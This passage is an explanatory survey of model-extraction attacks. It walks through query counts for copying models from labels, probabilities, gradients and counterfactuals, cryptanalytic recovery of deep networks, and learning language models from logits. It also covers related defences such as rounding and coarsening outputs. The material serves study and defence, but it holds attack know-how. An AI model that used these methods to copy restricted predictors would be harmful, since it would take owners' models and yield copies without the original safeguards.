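# Model extraction through APIs that return calibrated probabilities and explanations

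## What a scientific predictor returns and what it means to copy it

Model extraction means building an exact or approximate copy of a machine-learning model from its answers to queries. The copier never sees the model's parameters, the internal numbers set during training. The owner keeps those on a server and offers an application programming interface (API), which lets outside programs send inputs and receive outputs. With enough input-output pairs, a copier can train a second model to behave like the first or, in simple cases, solve for the parameters directly.

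Scientists want more from a predictor than an answer. They also want to know how probable the answer is, where the uncertainty comes from and what mechanism lies behind the predicted result. Each of these additions helps honest users but may also give a copier more to train on. Copying a restricted predictor matters because the owner's access rules do not bind the copy, so whoever holds it decides who can query it and what they can ask. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a statement by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, similarly warns that an illicit copy is unlikely to retain the original's safeguards.

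### Four answers to one query

Suppose a company restricts access to a model that predicts whether chemicals dissolve. The subject is harmless, and some real models of this kind are free software. They include the two presented in *Data-driven organic solubility prediction at the limit of aleatoric uncertainty* (Attia, Burns and colleagues, 2025), which predict the solubility of small molecules in organic solvents. A user asks the company's service whether ten grams of a certain compound will dissolve in a litre of ethanol at 25 °C. The service could return any of four things.

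| Type of answer | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| Label only | Yes |
| Probability | Yes, with probability 0.70 |
| Uncertainty decomposition | 0.70; of a total variance of 0.21, chance accounts for 0.17 and the model's ignorance for 0.04 |
| Causal explanation | 0.70; the low melting point indicates a weakly bound crystal, and the hydroxyl group forms hydrogen bonds with ethanol |

A label-only answer gives just the most likely outcome. For a yes-or-no question, it carries at most one bit of information, and a compound with a probability of 0.51 gets the same "yes" as one with 0.99, a difference that returning the probability would show. If a question has more than two outcomes, such as which of six solvents works best, the service can return full probabilities, one for each solvent, or a top-K output, which gives probabilities for only the K most likely. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues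 (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, ranked these outputs from the label alone up to the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. They expected an attacker to do better with each step up. A provider coarsens the output by moving down this ranking or by rounding the numbers.

A probability is calibrated if it matches frequencies. Take 100 compounds for which the service returned 0.70. If about 70 of them dissolve, and the same match holds at every other value the service returns, the predictor is calibrated. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, write the condition as

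E[y | p(x) = v] = v,

where y is 1 if compound x dissolves and 0 if it does not, p(x) is the predicted probability, and v is any value the predictor returns. This asks for less than it seems to. If 40 per cent of all compounds dissolve, a service that returns 0.40 every time meets the condition perfectly, and a copier who sends it a million queries learns one number. Such a service lacks sharpness, the term that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) uses for the information content of a predictor. Calibration by itself therefore gives a copier nothing to work with; the probability also has to vary from compound to compound.

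An uncertainty decomposition separates a prediction's uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which more data could reduce. For solubility, much of the aleatoric part comes from laboratory measurement. *DISSOLVR* (2026), another solubility model, defines aleatoric uncertainty as experimental noise together with disagreement between laboratories. Attia and colleagues put the resulting limit on accuracy at 0.5 to 1 on the log S scale, where one unit is a tenfold difference in solubility.

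To compute the split, a provider can put the same question to several models and compare their answers. Say the service runs four, and they return 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. The user sees the average, 0.70. In the variance form that *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts, the total is the average times one minus the average, the aleatoric part is the mean of p(1 − p) over the models, and the epistemic part is the variance of p between them:

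0.21 = 0.17 + 0.04.

If all four models had returned 0.7, the user would have seen the same 0.70, but the split would have been 0.21 aleatoric and 0 epistemic. The more common version replaces variance with entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) analyses this version. The total is the entropy of the average prediction (0.88 bits here), the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the separate predictions (0.73), and the epistemic part is the difference (0.15).

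In both versions the total follows from the probability, which the user already has, so for a yes-or-no question the decomposition adds one new number to the answer. Christensen and colleagues show that a finite set of models cannot produce every combination of the two parts, and that when all the models are confident of the same outcome, the aleatoric part must exceed the epistemic one. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the entropy formula can poorly estimate how much doubt further data would remove, and that researchers use the two words for several distinct quantities. Two services that both advertise an "epistemic uncertainty" could therefore give a copier quite different quantities.

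The causal explanation in the table is a statement about chemistry. Research on extraction has mostly tested explanations that describe the model instead. A gradient explanation reports how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. A counterfactual explanation gives a nearby input for which the model would have answered differently. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 attacks that exploit explanations, lists eight kinds of explanation signal, none of which is a causal account in words. But an explanation can be about both the chemistry and the model. If the service adds that the compound would stay solid without its hydroxyl group, the user learns the answers for two compounds from one query.

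### A design that returns rich answers as its normal product

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI as a safer alternative to AI agents that pursue their own goals. A Scientist AI would explain observations and estimate probabilities, and would have no goals to act on. Those explanations and probabilities would be its main product, whereas for most services they are optional additions to the label.

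The design has two parts. A world model takes in observations and produces a posterior distribution over causal theories, which means that it gives each theory a weight. The weight is proportional to the probability of the observations if the theory were true, multiplied by a prior that favours short theories: every additional bit in a theory's description halves it. An inference machine then takes a question X and a candidate answer Y, and returns the probability of Y. In the solubility example, X would describe the compound, the solvent and the temperature, and Y would be the statement "it dissolves". Ideally the machine averages over all theories T by weight:

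P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, T) · P(T | data).

The theories correspond to the four models above, and the spread of weight among them represents epistemic uncertainty. Nobody could list every theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the sum over them.

Bengio and colleagues want these outputs mainly for safety. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, a system that settles on a single theory may miss the danger, while one that averages over both will still account for it. The probability also lets the system act as a guardrail, which blocks another AI's action when the estimated chance of harm passes a threshold. The operator can use a confidence interval around the estimate to decide when to set a stricter threshold. Researchers can use the distribution over theories to choose the experiment that would best distinguish them. The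 explanations let people see why the system gave an answer and ask for more detail on any step. A bare label would serve none of these purposes, so a provider that coarsened the system's answers would give up part of what the system is for.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use different names for the parts in a later, more formal paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. A Predictor takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior probability that y is true. An Explainer proposes further statements that bear on the query, like the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor estimates how likely those statements are to be true, and the system can average over several sets of them to improve the final estimate. It can also return the statements to the user as an explanation trace. If a provider also released the probabilities of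 those statements, a copier would get several probabilities from one query.

A deployment layer between the Predictor and the user can withhold an answer when a guardrail estimates that the risk of harm is too high. This layer is separate from Q(y | x), so a student model trained only on released probabilities would lack it, but the student would also have no examples of the withheld answers and would have to extrapolate them from similar cases. The safety argument in the 2026 paper covers harm that originates in the Predictor and explicitly excludes misuse by people. Both papers describe a research programme and specify parts of the training pipeline only as requirements, so evidence on how easily someone could copy such a predictor has to come from other kinds of model.

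### Distillation and the three aims of extraction

The usual way to copy a model is distillation, in which one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the 2025 Scientist AI proposal suggests distilling a general system into narrow predictors for single fields of science. Distillation becomes a form of extraction when the teacher's owner has not permitted it.

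How good a copy has to be depends on what the copier wants, and Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three aims. The easiest is task accuracy, which requires the copy to be correct as often as the original. A second, fidelity, requires the copy to give the same answers as the original, including when the original is wrong. Suppose the solubility service is right about 90 compounds out of 100. A copy that is also right about 90, but errs on ten different compounds, is as accurate as the service but agrees with it on only 80. A copy that repeats the ten original errors has the same accuracy and complete fidelity. An attacker who wants to find the original's weaknesses by studying a copy at leisure needs those errors, but someone who only wants a working solubility model does not.

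The most demanding aim is functional equivalence, where the copy and the original agree on every possible input. Even a functionally equivalent copy may not have the original parameters, because in many common networks different sets of parameters produce the same answers. For example, if a unit passes on positive signals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, doubling everything that feeds into it and halving the weights on its output does not change the network's behavior. From answers alone, a copier can at best find one of the sets of parameters that produce them.

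Jagielski and colleagues measure fidelity by comparing labels, which is not enough when the probabilities matter. A copy that returns 0.51 where the original returns 0.99 counts as agreeing with it. Checking that the copy is calibrated is not enough either, because two calibrated predictors can give different probabilities for the same case. Gopalan and Hu note that one may forecast a 60 per cent chance of rain and another 30 per cent for the same day. Testing whether a copy reproduces a probabilistic predictor therefore requires comparing the probabilities themselves.

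### Holding the copier's means fixed

How hard extraction is also depends on the copier's resources. To test one distillation defence against a common standard, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker by three things. The query budget is the number of calls the copier can make. The data budget is the number of distinct inputs the copier has available to submit. The interface profile covers what the API accepts, what processing the provider applies, and what the API returns. Computation on the copier's own machines, including training the student model, is not counted.

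The number of compounds a copier has can easily differ from the number of calls it can make. A copier with 1,000 compounds and 5,000 calls can ask about each compound five times. With a language model that picks its words partly at random, the five answers will differ and each may be useful. The Scientist AI proposal is for a system that keeps no memory between calls and returns the same result for the same query, so the 4,000 repeat calls would add no information. A copier with 5,000 compounds and 1,000 calls has to choose which compounds matter most.

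Providers decide what their APIs accept and return, and they change it. Libon and colleagues report that many providers have restricted access to token probabilities (the numbers a language model assigns to each possible next piece of text) because of the risk of extraction, and that Anthropic's newer models no longer let users dictate the opening of a response. The phrase "black-box access" does not capture such differences. Oksuz and colleagues point out that it can describe an API that returns only labels or one that returns the full gradient, and that the parameters stay hidden in both cases.

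With these terms the central question becomes precise: with everything else held fixed, how many queries does the richer answer save? Choose a target, say 95 per cent fidelity on a given set of compounds. Count the queries a copier needs with labels only, then count again for the same copier, with the same knowledge and the same compounds, when the service also returns probabilities. If the counts were 1,000 and 200, the probability would save 800 queries and make copying five times cheaper in calls. Oksuz and colleagues give the matching formula for explanations at a fixed query budget:

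Δ = M(with explanation) − M(without explanation),

where M is a measure of success such as fidelity, and the attacker, the background knowledge and the rest of the output stay the same. They add that many published studies break this rule, because the attack with explanations also uses a different query strategy or training method, and the gain then mixes several causes.

Background knowledge can change the number of queries needed as much as the interface does. Someone copying the hypothetical solubility service could start from one of the free models that Attia and colleagues released, and would need queries only for the compounds where its predictions differ from the service's. Richer answers would then reduce only that smaller number of queries.

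## What mathematics proves about recovering a model from its answers

For a simple model, the number of queries that a richer answer saves follows from algebra, without any experiment. Suppose the solubility service runs a logistic regression with 50 inputs, such as the compound's melting point and the temperature:

p = sigmoid(w · x + b), where sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Here x is the list of 50 inputs, w is a list of 50 weights and b is a constant. The service multiplies each input by its weight, then adds the products and b to get a score. The sigmoid turns the score into a probability. A score of zero gives 0.5, so the label is "yes" when the score is positive. The copier knows that the model is a logistic regression, may send any 50 numbers as input, and wants to find the 51 parameters.

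| What the service returns | Queries needed | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Label | At least 1,000, at 20 bits per parameter | The scale of the parameters |
| Exact probability | 51 | Nothing |
| Exact probability and gradient | 1 | Nothing |
| Label and exact Euclidean counterfactual | 1 | The scale of the parameters |

### A logistic regression with 50 inputs

Undoing the sigmoid turns each exact probability into a linear equation:

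ln(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + b.

The copier knows the left side and x, so the only unknowns are the 50 weights and b. Sending all zeros gives b. Setting the first input to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the first weight plus b, and 49 more queries of this kind give the other weights. Any other 51 inputs work too, as long as none of the resulting equations can be derived from the others. With 50 queries or fewer, infinitely many models would still fit the answers. Tramèr and colleagues used this kind of equation-solving against commercial services in 2016.

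However many labels the copier collects, they determine the parameters only up to a common scale. Doubling all 51 parameters doubles every score but changes no score's sign, so every label stays the same, even though the probability for a compound with a score of 1 rises from 0.73 to 0.88. The copier therefore has 50 numbers to find from labels. If each is needed to 20 bits, or about six decimal digits, there are 2^1000 candidate models. Since k yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^k models, no strategy can succeed on every model with fewer than 1,000 queries.

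Bisection comes close to that limit. The copier takes one input that the service labels "yes" and another that it labels "no", queries the midpoint, and keeps the half whose ends have different labels. Twenty rounds locate the decision boundary on that line to about one part in a million. Because the boundary is flat, 50 points in general position on it determine it, so the copier needs about 1,000 queries, plus a few to find the starting points.

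Extracting the model from exact probabilities thus takes about one-twentieth as many queries as extracting it from labels, because each parameter has 20 bits. The advantage shrinks if the service rounds its probabilities. A probability with two decimal places can take only 101 values, so each answer provides at most 6.7 bits, and recovering 51 parameters of 20 bits each requires at least 154 queries.

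Exact recovery depends on the precision of the probabilities, not their calibration. Doubling the parameters of a calibrated model makes it overconfident, but the same 51 equations recover it just as easily. Calibration could help a copier who gets only labels from the model but has laboratory results to compare against. The copier can choose the parameter scale at which the copy's probabilities match those results, and if the original is calibrated, that will be its scale too.

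The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so a gradient explanation returns one slope for each input:

gradient of p = p(1 − p) w.

If the service returns 0.70 and a slope of 0.042 for the first input, the first weight is 0.042 / 0.21 = 0.2. The other 49 weights follow in the same way, and b is the score minus the weighted inputs. The copier still receives 51 numbers, but in one answer.

An exact Euclidean counterfactual is the point x′ on the decision boundary that lies closest to x by ordinary straight-line distance. The shortest path to a flat surface meets it at a right angle. The weights w also point at a right angle to the boundary, since moving along the boundary leaves the score at zero. The step x′ − x therefore points along w or directly against it, and the boundary consists of every point z for which

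(x′ − x) · (z − x′) = 0.

The label of x settles which side is "yes". The scale is still missing, because a model with doubled parameters has the same boundary and returns the same counterfactual. If the service gives the exact probability of x as well, the scale follows, and one query again yields everything:

w = −ln(p / (1 − p)) · (x′ − x) / |x′ − x|².

If the service averages four logistic regressions to provide an uncertainty decomposition, the copier has to recover 204 unknowns. Each query gives one equation if the service returns only the average, and two if it also returns the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Counting equations therefore suggests a minimum of 204 queries without the epistemic part and 102 with it, so returning it could save a copier at most about half the queries. However, these equations are no longer linear, and the count does not show that anyone could solve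 them.

### Less convenient counterfactuals, and trees

The single-query result depends on how the service measures distance. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) derives the number of queries needed under other measures. If the service minimises the sum of the absolute changes, it changes only the input with the largest weight, so the copier learns which weight is largest but little about the other 49. If the service minimises the largest single change, it moves every input by the same amount, and the copier learns only the signs of the weights. In both cases each counterfactual provides one point on the boundary, and the paper proves that 51 suitably chosen queries suffice for 50 inputs.

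Robust counterfactuals lie far enough past the boundary to remain valid after a small disturbance. Copying a model from them takes twice as many queries, one counterfactual and one label with Euclidean distance and 51 of each with the other two measures, provided the copier knows the size of the safety margin. A provider that has to offer counterfactuals can therefore raise the number of queries needed about fiftyfold by its choice of distance, although 51 queries is still very few.

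A copier may also have to work with answers to queries that someone else chose. For this case, Otto and colleagues describe every point whose label the copier can deduce without another query. Their test computes the highest score that any linear model consistent with the known answers could give the point. If that score is negative, the label must be "no". The points that can be deduced may lie well beyond the known ones. For example, in a model with a single input, a "no" at 3 and a "yes" at 5 imply a "yes" at 6.

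All these results assume that any list of real numbers is a valid input and that the counterfactual is exactly the nearest input with the opposite answer. A chemistry service would probably break both assumptions. Its inputs come from molecules, and the nearest real molecule with the opposite answer would usually lie some way past the boundary, in a direction only roughly perpendicular to it. One such counterfactual would narrow down the weights but not determine them exactly.

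A decision tree compares one input feature at a time with a threshold, which divides the input space into boxes with one label each. The labels of finitely many tested points cannot rule out a thin box between those points, but a counterfactual query can, if the service will search a region the copier chooses and report that it contains no point with a different label.

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) describes an attack that copies a decision tree using counterfactuals, the nearest points with a different label. It starts by querying the centre of the input space. In the paper's example, with two inputs between 0 and 1, the centre (0.5, 0.5) has the counterfactual (0.5, 0.4), so the tree must have a threshold at 0.4 on the second input. The attack splits the space at that threshold and repeats the process in each piece until no piece contains a counterfactual.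 The copy then agrees with the original everywhere. The method also works on random forests and other combinations of trees, because one large tree can represent any of them. Earlier exact attacks on trees relied on the service to identify the leaf, or final box, that each input fell into.

This certainty can require many queries. With ten thresholds on each of three inputs, the bound that Khouna and colleagues prove is 2,661 queries, about 44 times what an attacker who already knew the tree might need to confirm it. With one threshold on each of 50 inputs, the bound exceeds 10^15. They also prove that no other method of repeatedly dividing the space has a better worst case. Real trees are usually much simpler than the worst case, and an attacker can stop at any time and still have a working, if imperfect, copy.

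### Gradients of a small neural network

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, asked how much of the gradient's advantage survives in a neural network. They studied a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of h units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces a negative result with zero, a rule known as ReLU (rectified linear unit). The output is a weighted sum over the units:

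f(x) = Σ w_i · max(A_i · x, 0),

where A_i holds the weights into unit i and w_i is the weight on its output. Each query returns the value f(x) and its gradient.

They prove that order h log h queries are enough, with high probability, to build a network that agrees with the original on every input. The number of inputs does not appear in the bound. The proof works because the gradient stays constant until some unit switches on or off:

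1. Pick a random line through the input space. Each unit switches exactly once along it.
2. Find a switching point by binary search, comparing gradients at the two ends of a shrinking interval.
3. Subtract the gradient on one side from the gradient on the other. The difference is w_i A_i or its negative, because only unit i has changed.
4. Repeat until all h units are found, then use 2h values of f to set up linear equations that settle the signs.

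The theorem assumes that each list A_i has Euclidean length one, that no two lists are parallel, and that the lists are linearly independent, meaning that no list is a weighted sum of the others. Anyone can rewrite a network to satisfy the first two assumptions, but the third rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs. The theorem also assumes that the network has no constants added inside its units and that the service returns exact gradients for arbitrary inputs.

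Without gradients, a copier needs at least on the order of dh queries. Milli and colleagues call these "membership queries", and Oksuz and colleagues describe them as label queries, but in the theorem each one returns the numerical value f(x). The proven reduction from using gradients, a factor of roughly d, is therefore relative to queries that return exact numbers. Queries that return only labels would require even more. A network with 784 inputs (d) and 100 hidden units (h) has 78,500 parameters, so a copier who receives one number per query needs about that many queries. A value with its gradient contains 785 numbers, which lowers the minimum to 100. At 20 bits per parameter, yes-or-no labels would require more than 1.5 million queries.

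Milli and colleagues also tested gradients on networks that the theorem does not cover. They trained one copy to match the original's predictions and another to match both its predictions and its gradients. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the second copy of a convolutional network reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 queries, while the copy trained on predictions alone needed 1,000. Using gradients reduced the number of queries by a factor of about 1,000 for a one-layer network, 100 for small networks and only 10 for two larger ones, VGG11 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

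The copy's architecture also mattered, and gradients helped very little when ResNet-18 was trained to imitate VGG11. Averaging the gradient over slightly altered inputs, as providers often do to make explanations more readable, had almost no effect on the attack. Gradients helped more when the attacker had no digit images and sent random noise. With gradients, 10 queries gave 84 per cent accuracy on the MNIST convolutional network, while 10,000 queries without them gave 71 per cent.

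These results measure how many calls gradients save, but each gradient contains many more numbers than a prediction. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so ten gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers, while 1,000 predictions over ten digits contain 10,000. Most of the advantage may come from the amount of information in each answer. Needing fewer calls still helps if the provider charges for calls or limits them. Milli and colleagues measured accuracy rather than fidelity, so the tests do not show whether the copies also repeated the original's errors.

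### Deep networks, from exact outputs and from labels alone

Cryptographers have extended exact recovery to networks with many hidden layers. These networks resemble ciphers because both alternate secret linear steps with a public non-linear one. In the easier version of the problem, the copier sees exact logits. As the copier moves the input along a line, the output changes at a steady rate until a hidden unit switches on or off, which makes the rate jump. Each jump gives an equation about that unit, and the copier solves the network one layer at a time. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) traces this work. A 2020 attack recovered each unit's weights up to an unknown sign in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows as a fixed power of the network's size. Finding the signs could still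 take exponential time, with the work doubling for each extra unit. In 2024 Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a polynomial-time method for the signs and applied it to a network with about 1.25 million parameters.

These attacks assume logits with 64 bits of precision, because the copier must detect tiny changes in slope. Rounding the outputs to a few digits hides most of those changes, so a well-calibrated service that rounds would resist these attacks better than a badly calibrated one that returned full precision.

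A copier who receives only labels cannot see slopes, and for a long time this looked like a much stronger barrier. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first label-only attack that, in theory, produces a functionally equivalent copy. The attack used a polynomial number of queries but exponential computing time, and Carlini and colleagues report that it could be demonstrated only on networks with up to four hidden neurons.

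Carlini and colleagues then developed a method that needs only polynomially many queries and polynomial time. The network's decision boundary is made of flat pieces and bends wherever a hidden unit switches. A copier can locate the boundary by bisection, as in the logistic regression, and follow it to a bend. With enough bends, the copier can work out each unit's weights. Carlini and colleagues reported extracting all 935,370 parameters of a network with 832 hidden units trained on CIFAR-10. The sign search in the earlier label-only attack would have taken 2^256 steps on that network.

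*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) qualified this result by examining units that are almost always switched on. The copier has to see a unit switch to learn its weights, and in deep networks some units switch so rarely that the expected number of queries grows exponentially with depth. Ignoring such a unit introduces errors that stop the attack at the next layer. The paper gives a partial workaround that recovers the missing weights from their effect on deeper layers. The resulting copy is correct as long as the unit stays on, which it nearly always does.

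Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that the 2024 tests on trained networks were not entirely black-box. For the sign step, Carlini and colleagues had computed the boundary's direction and the switching points from the network's internal values. They later added a fully black-box demonstration, but on a network with artificially constructed weights. Ito and colleagues replace the sign step with a calculation on data the copier has already collected, so it usually requires no further queries. With it, they achieved what they believe is the first fully black-box, label-only extraction of trained deep networks. Their targets had 16 units per layer and four or six hidden layers, and the copies agreed with the originals on more than 98 per cent of 100,000 random inputs.

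Attacks that see only labels once took exponential effort, while those that see exact outputs took polynomial effort. Both are now often polynomial, but labels still require many more queries. For the network with 935,370 parameters, a copier who sees ten exact logits per query needs at least about 94,000 queries. A label that names one of ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, so recovering 20 bits per parameter takes at least 5.6 million queries. All the attacks also assume that the copier knows the network's layout, can send arbitrary real numbers, and is copying a plain network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

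As with logistic regression, a copy of a deep network made only from labels does not recover the scale of the logits. Ito and colleagues note that adding the same quantity to every logit leaves all labels unchanged, as does multiplying every logit by the same positive number. Only the multiplication changes the probabilities, making the model more or less confident.

### Language models and low logit rank

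Language models have far more parameters than any network in these attacks, so theorists have instead tried to build a different model that produces nearly the same probabilities. Two papers supply the main results. The first, *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), identifies a regularity in the probabilities. It can be described with a table that has a row for every possible prompt and a column for every pairing of a possible continuation with a candidate next token. Each cell holds the token's log-probability after that prompt and continuation, measured against the average over all tokens. Even though the table is enormous, if it has rank d, then every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows. The model has "low logit rank" if d is small.

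Golowich and colleagues measured parts of this table, with up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations, for five open models with about one to seven billion parameters. All five tables were close to low-rank. In OLMo-7b, the strength of the i-th independent pattern fell roughly as i^(−0.536). When the exponent is above 0.5, as it is here, a fixed rank achieves a given accuracy however large the table becomes. Below 0.5, the necessary rank grows with the table. An untrained copy of the smaller OLMo-1b had an exponent of 0.374, so the structure comes from training.

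The researchers also used the structure to generate a continuation of a target prompt. They wrote the target as a weighted sum of unrelated prompts made of scrambled words, then combined the model's probabilities for those prompts to produce the text. The output clearly drew on the target, although they had needed some queries that included it to find the weights.

Golowich and colleagues prove that if the rank is exactly d, an algorithm can learn a close approximation of the model in polynomial time. The number of queries grows as a fixed power of the rank, the vocabulary size, the text length and the required accuracy. Each query must return the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary. The second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), extends the theorem to models whose rank is only approximately low. The algorithm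 collects a set of basis prompts and a set of test continuations. It tries to express new text in terms of the basis prompts and checks the result against the real model. Whenever the check fails, it adds the continuation that exposed the error to the test set and starts again. In a table of rank d, only about d such failures can occur at each position in the text, so the process ends.

The theorem does not yet cover real models. It requires the approximation error to shrink as a high power of the rank d, but in the model that Golowich and colleagues measured, OLMo2-1b, the error fell only as about d^(−0.1). At that rate, halving the error takes a rank 1,024 times as large. They also ran a simplified version of the method on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and obtained a copy of rank 4,000 that produced readable but odd sentences. Another obstacle is that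 commercial services typically return only top-K outputs, which leave the remaining probabilities ambiguous, as Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*. A predictor like the one Bengio and colleagues propose, which returns the probability of one chosen statement per call, would let a copier assemble the full list, but only by making one call for each candidate.

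The papers also show that samples alone can be too little to recover a model, but their example demonstrates the value of choosing queries, not the value of seeing probabilities instead of labels. The example is a problem called noisy parity, which even a model of rank 2 can encode. The model generates a string of random bits, then a final bit that usually indicates whether a secret subset of the earlier bits has an odd or even sum. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can find the subset from such strings. A copier who can choose prompts can find it easily by starting from 100 zeros and changing one bit at a time to see which changes reverse the likelier final bit. This takes 101 queries, even if the service returns only labels.

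The way the algorithm works gives better evidence that exact probabilities help. When it builds one row from others, it may divide log-probabilities by a large factor, which magnifies differences between rare events. Suppose one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion. A thousand samples from each would almost certainly not reveal the difference. But if the algorithm divides the log-odds by ten, the two probabilities become about 0.20 and 0.11. An exact log-probability reveals the difference in one query. Golowich and colleagues say this is why earlier methods based on sampling fail here, though they do not prove that every such method must.

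### What a causal graph would be worth

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. No published extraction attack appears to use one, and none of the 13 extraction studies that Oksuz and colleagues review relies on one. We can therefore only infer how useful a causal graph would be to someone copying a model. The closest proven results concern scientists who have to find a graph by experiment.

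Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines proved in 2005 that, in the worst case, log₂(N) + 1 experiments are necessary and sufficient to find the causal graph over N variables, if each experiment can randomise any number of variables at once. If each can randomise only one, the number rises to N − 1. For 64 variables, that means 63 experiments instead of 7. The proofs assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops, and enough data in each experiment to rule out chance. A copier could run the same experiments on a predictor that answers questions about interventions, but each experiment would take many queries. If the service returned the complete graph with its first answer, the copier would not need to run the experiments.

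The graph would still not be a copy of the predictor, because it shows which variables matter but not how much. In the logistic regression, suppose the graph has arrows to solubility from only five of the 50 inputs, and the model uses only those five. The copier then has six parameters to find. With exact probabilities, the number of queries needed falls from 51 to 6, and with labels, the minimum falls from 1,000 to 100. With gradients, the copier needs one query with or without the graph.

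The graph's share of this saving depends on what the copier already knew. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five inputs from 50, so naming the right five conveys about 21 bits. A copier who already knew that only five inputs mattered, but not which ones, would need at least 122 labels instead of 100. The graph saves far more labels for a copier who had no reason to expect so simple a model.

A graph may also describe the chemistry correctly but not the model. If the model relies on a sixth property that is only correlated with one of the causes, a copier who trusts the graph will leave that property out. The copy could then be as accurate as the original, or more so, and still have lower fidelity.

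## Why a calibrated probability teaches more than a single answer

Solving for a model's parameters requires knowing its architecture and being able to send it any input. Most attackers have neither advantage, so they train a student model on the answers to ordinary queries. Copying then becomes a statistical estimation problem, and a richer answer, such as a calibrated probability, helps mainly by removing noise.

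### What one probability is worth in repeated answers

Suppose the solubility service replies in text and picks each reply at random according to its own probabilities, as language models usually do. For a compound with a probability of 0.3, it replies "yes" in about three calls out of ten. If a copier asks n times and takes the share of "yes" replies as an estimate, the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) is

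√(p(1 − p) / n).

If an API returns only sampled answers, and gives a particular answer with probability p = 0.3, estimating p with a standard error of 0.01 takes p(1 − p) / 0.01² = 0.21 / 0.0001 = 2,100 independent calls. An API that returns the probability provides that precision in one call.

This calculation assumes that each call produces an independent random draw. A label-only service instead always returns the more likely outcome, so it would answer "no" 2,100 times, and the copier would learn only that p is below 0.5. The calculation also assumes that the replies follow the probability the service would have stated. Many language models have a temperature setting that makes likely replies more or less dominant. Halving it squares the odds, so a compound with a probability of 0.3 gets "yes" in only 16 per cent of replies. Unless the copier knows the setting and corrects for it, 2,100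 calls would then give a precise estimate of about 0.16 instead of 0.3.

A probability keeps much of its usefulness when rounded. If the service rounds to the nearest 0.1, the exact value is within 0.05 of the answer. If all values in that range are equally likely, the mean squared error is 0.1² / 12, or about 0.00083. For a probability of 0.7, the average of n draws has a mean squared error of 0.21 / n, so the rounded answer is about as accurate as the average of 0.21 / 0.00083, or roughly 250, draws. Rounding to two decimals raises this to about 25,000. The number is lower near zero, where draws are less noisy. An answer of 0.0, which covers probabilities from 0 to 0.05, is as accurate as about 29 draws. Unlike an average of draws, a rounded answer does not become more accurate when the query is repeated.

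A stated probability can also contain random noise, for example when the Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose averages over a few sampled statements. If the probabilities from single samples had a standard deviation of 0.05, an average over four would have a standard error of 0.025, and one answer would be as informative as 336 draws.

*A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method in which one teacher answer similarly counts for a set number of observations, λ. The method uses the teacher's probabilities, p, to set a prior on the student's probabilities. This prior is a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over lists of probabilities) with parameters 1 + λp, which is the same distribution that would result from starting with a uniform prior and seeing λ draws in the proportions p.

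Language models trained on a teacher's answers learn modestly more from a few answers per question than from one. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, trained small students on biomedical answers sampled from GPT-2, an early language model. The similarity between the students' answers and the correct ones, on a scale with a maximum of 1, was 0.319 after training on one teacher answer per question, 0.346 with three and 0.353 with five. Students trained on single answers also gave a narrower range of answers than the teacher, because they had seen only one of the many answers it might have given to each question.

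### Noise at one input and inputs never asked about

The figure of 2,100 applies to one compound, but a copier wants a model that works on many. Knowing the exact probability for one compound does not reveal the probabilities for the others. The total saving depends on how much of the copier's error comes from noisy answers and how much from compounds missing from the sample.

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, give this a formal basis. A student learns by reducing its average loss, a measure of how badly its predictions fit the answers. With N randomly chosen inputs and one sampled answer for each, the variance of that average is

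(B + W) / N,

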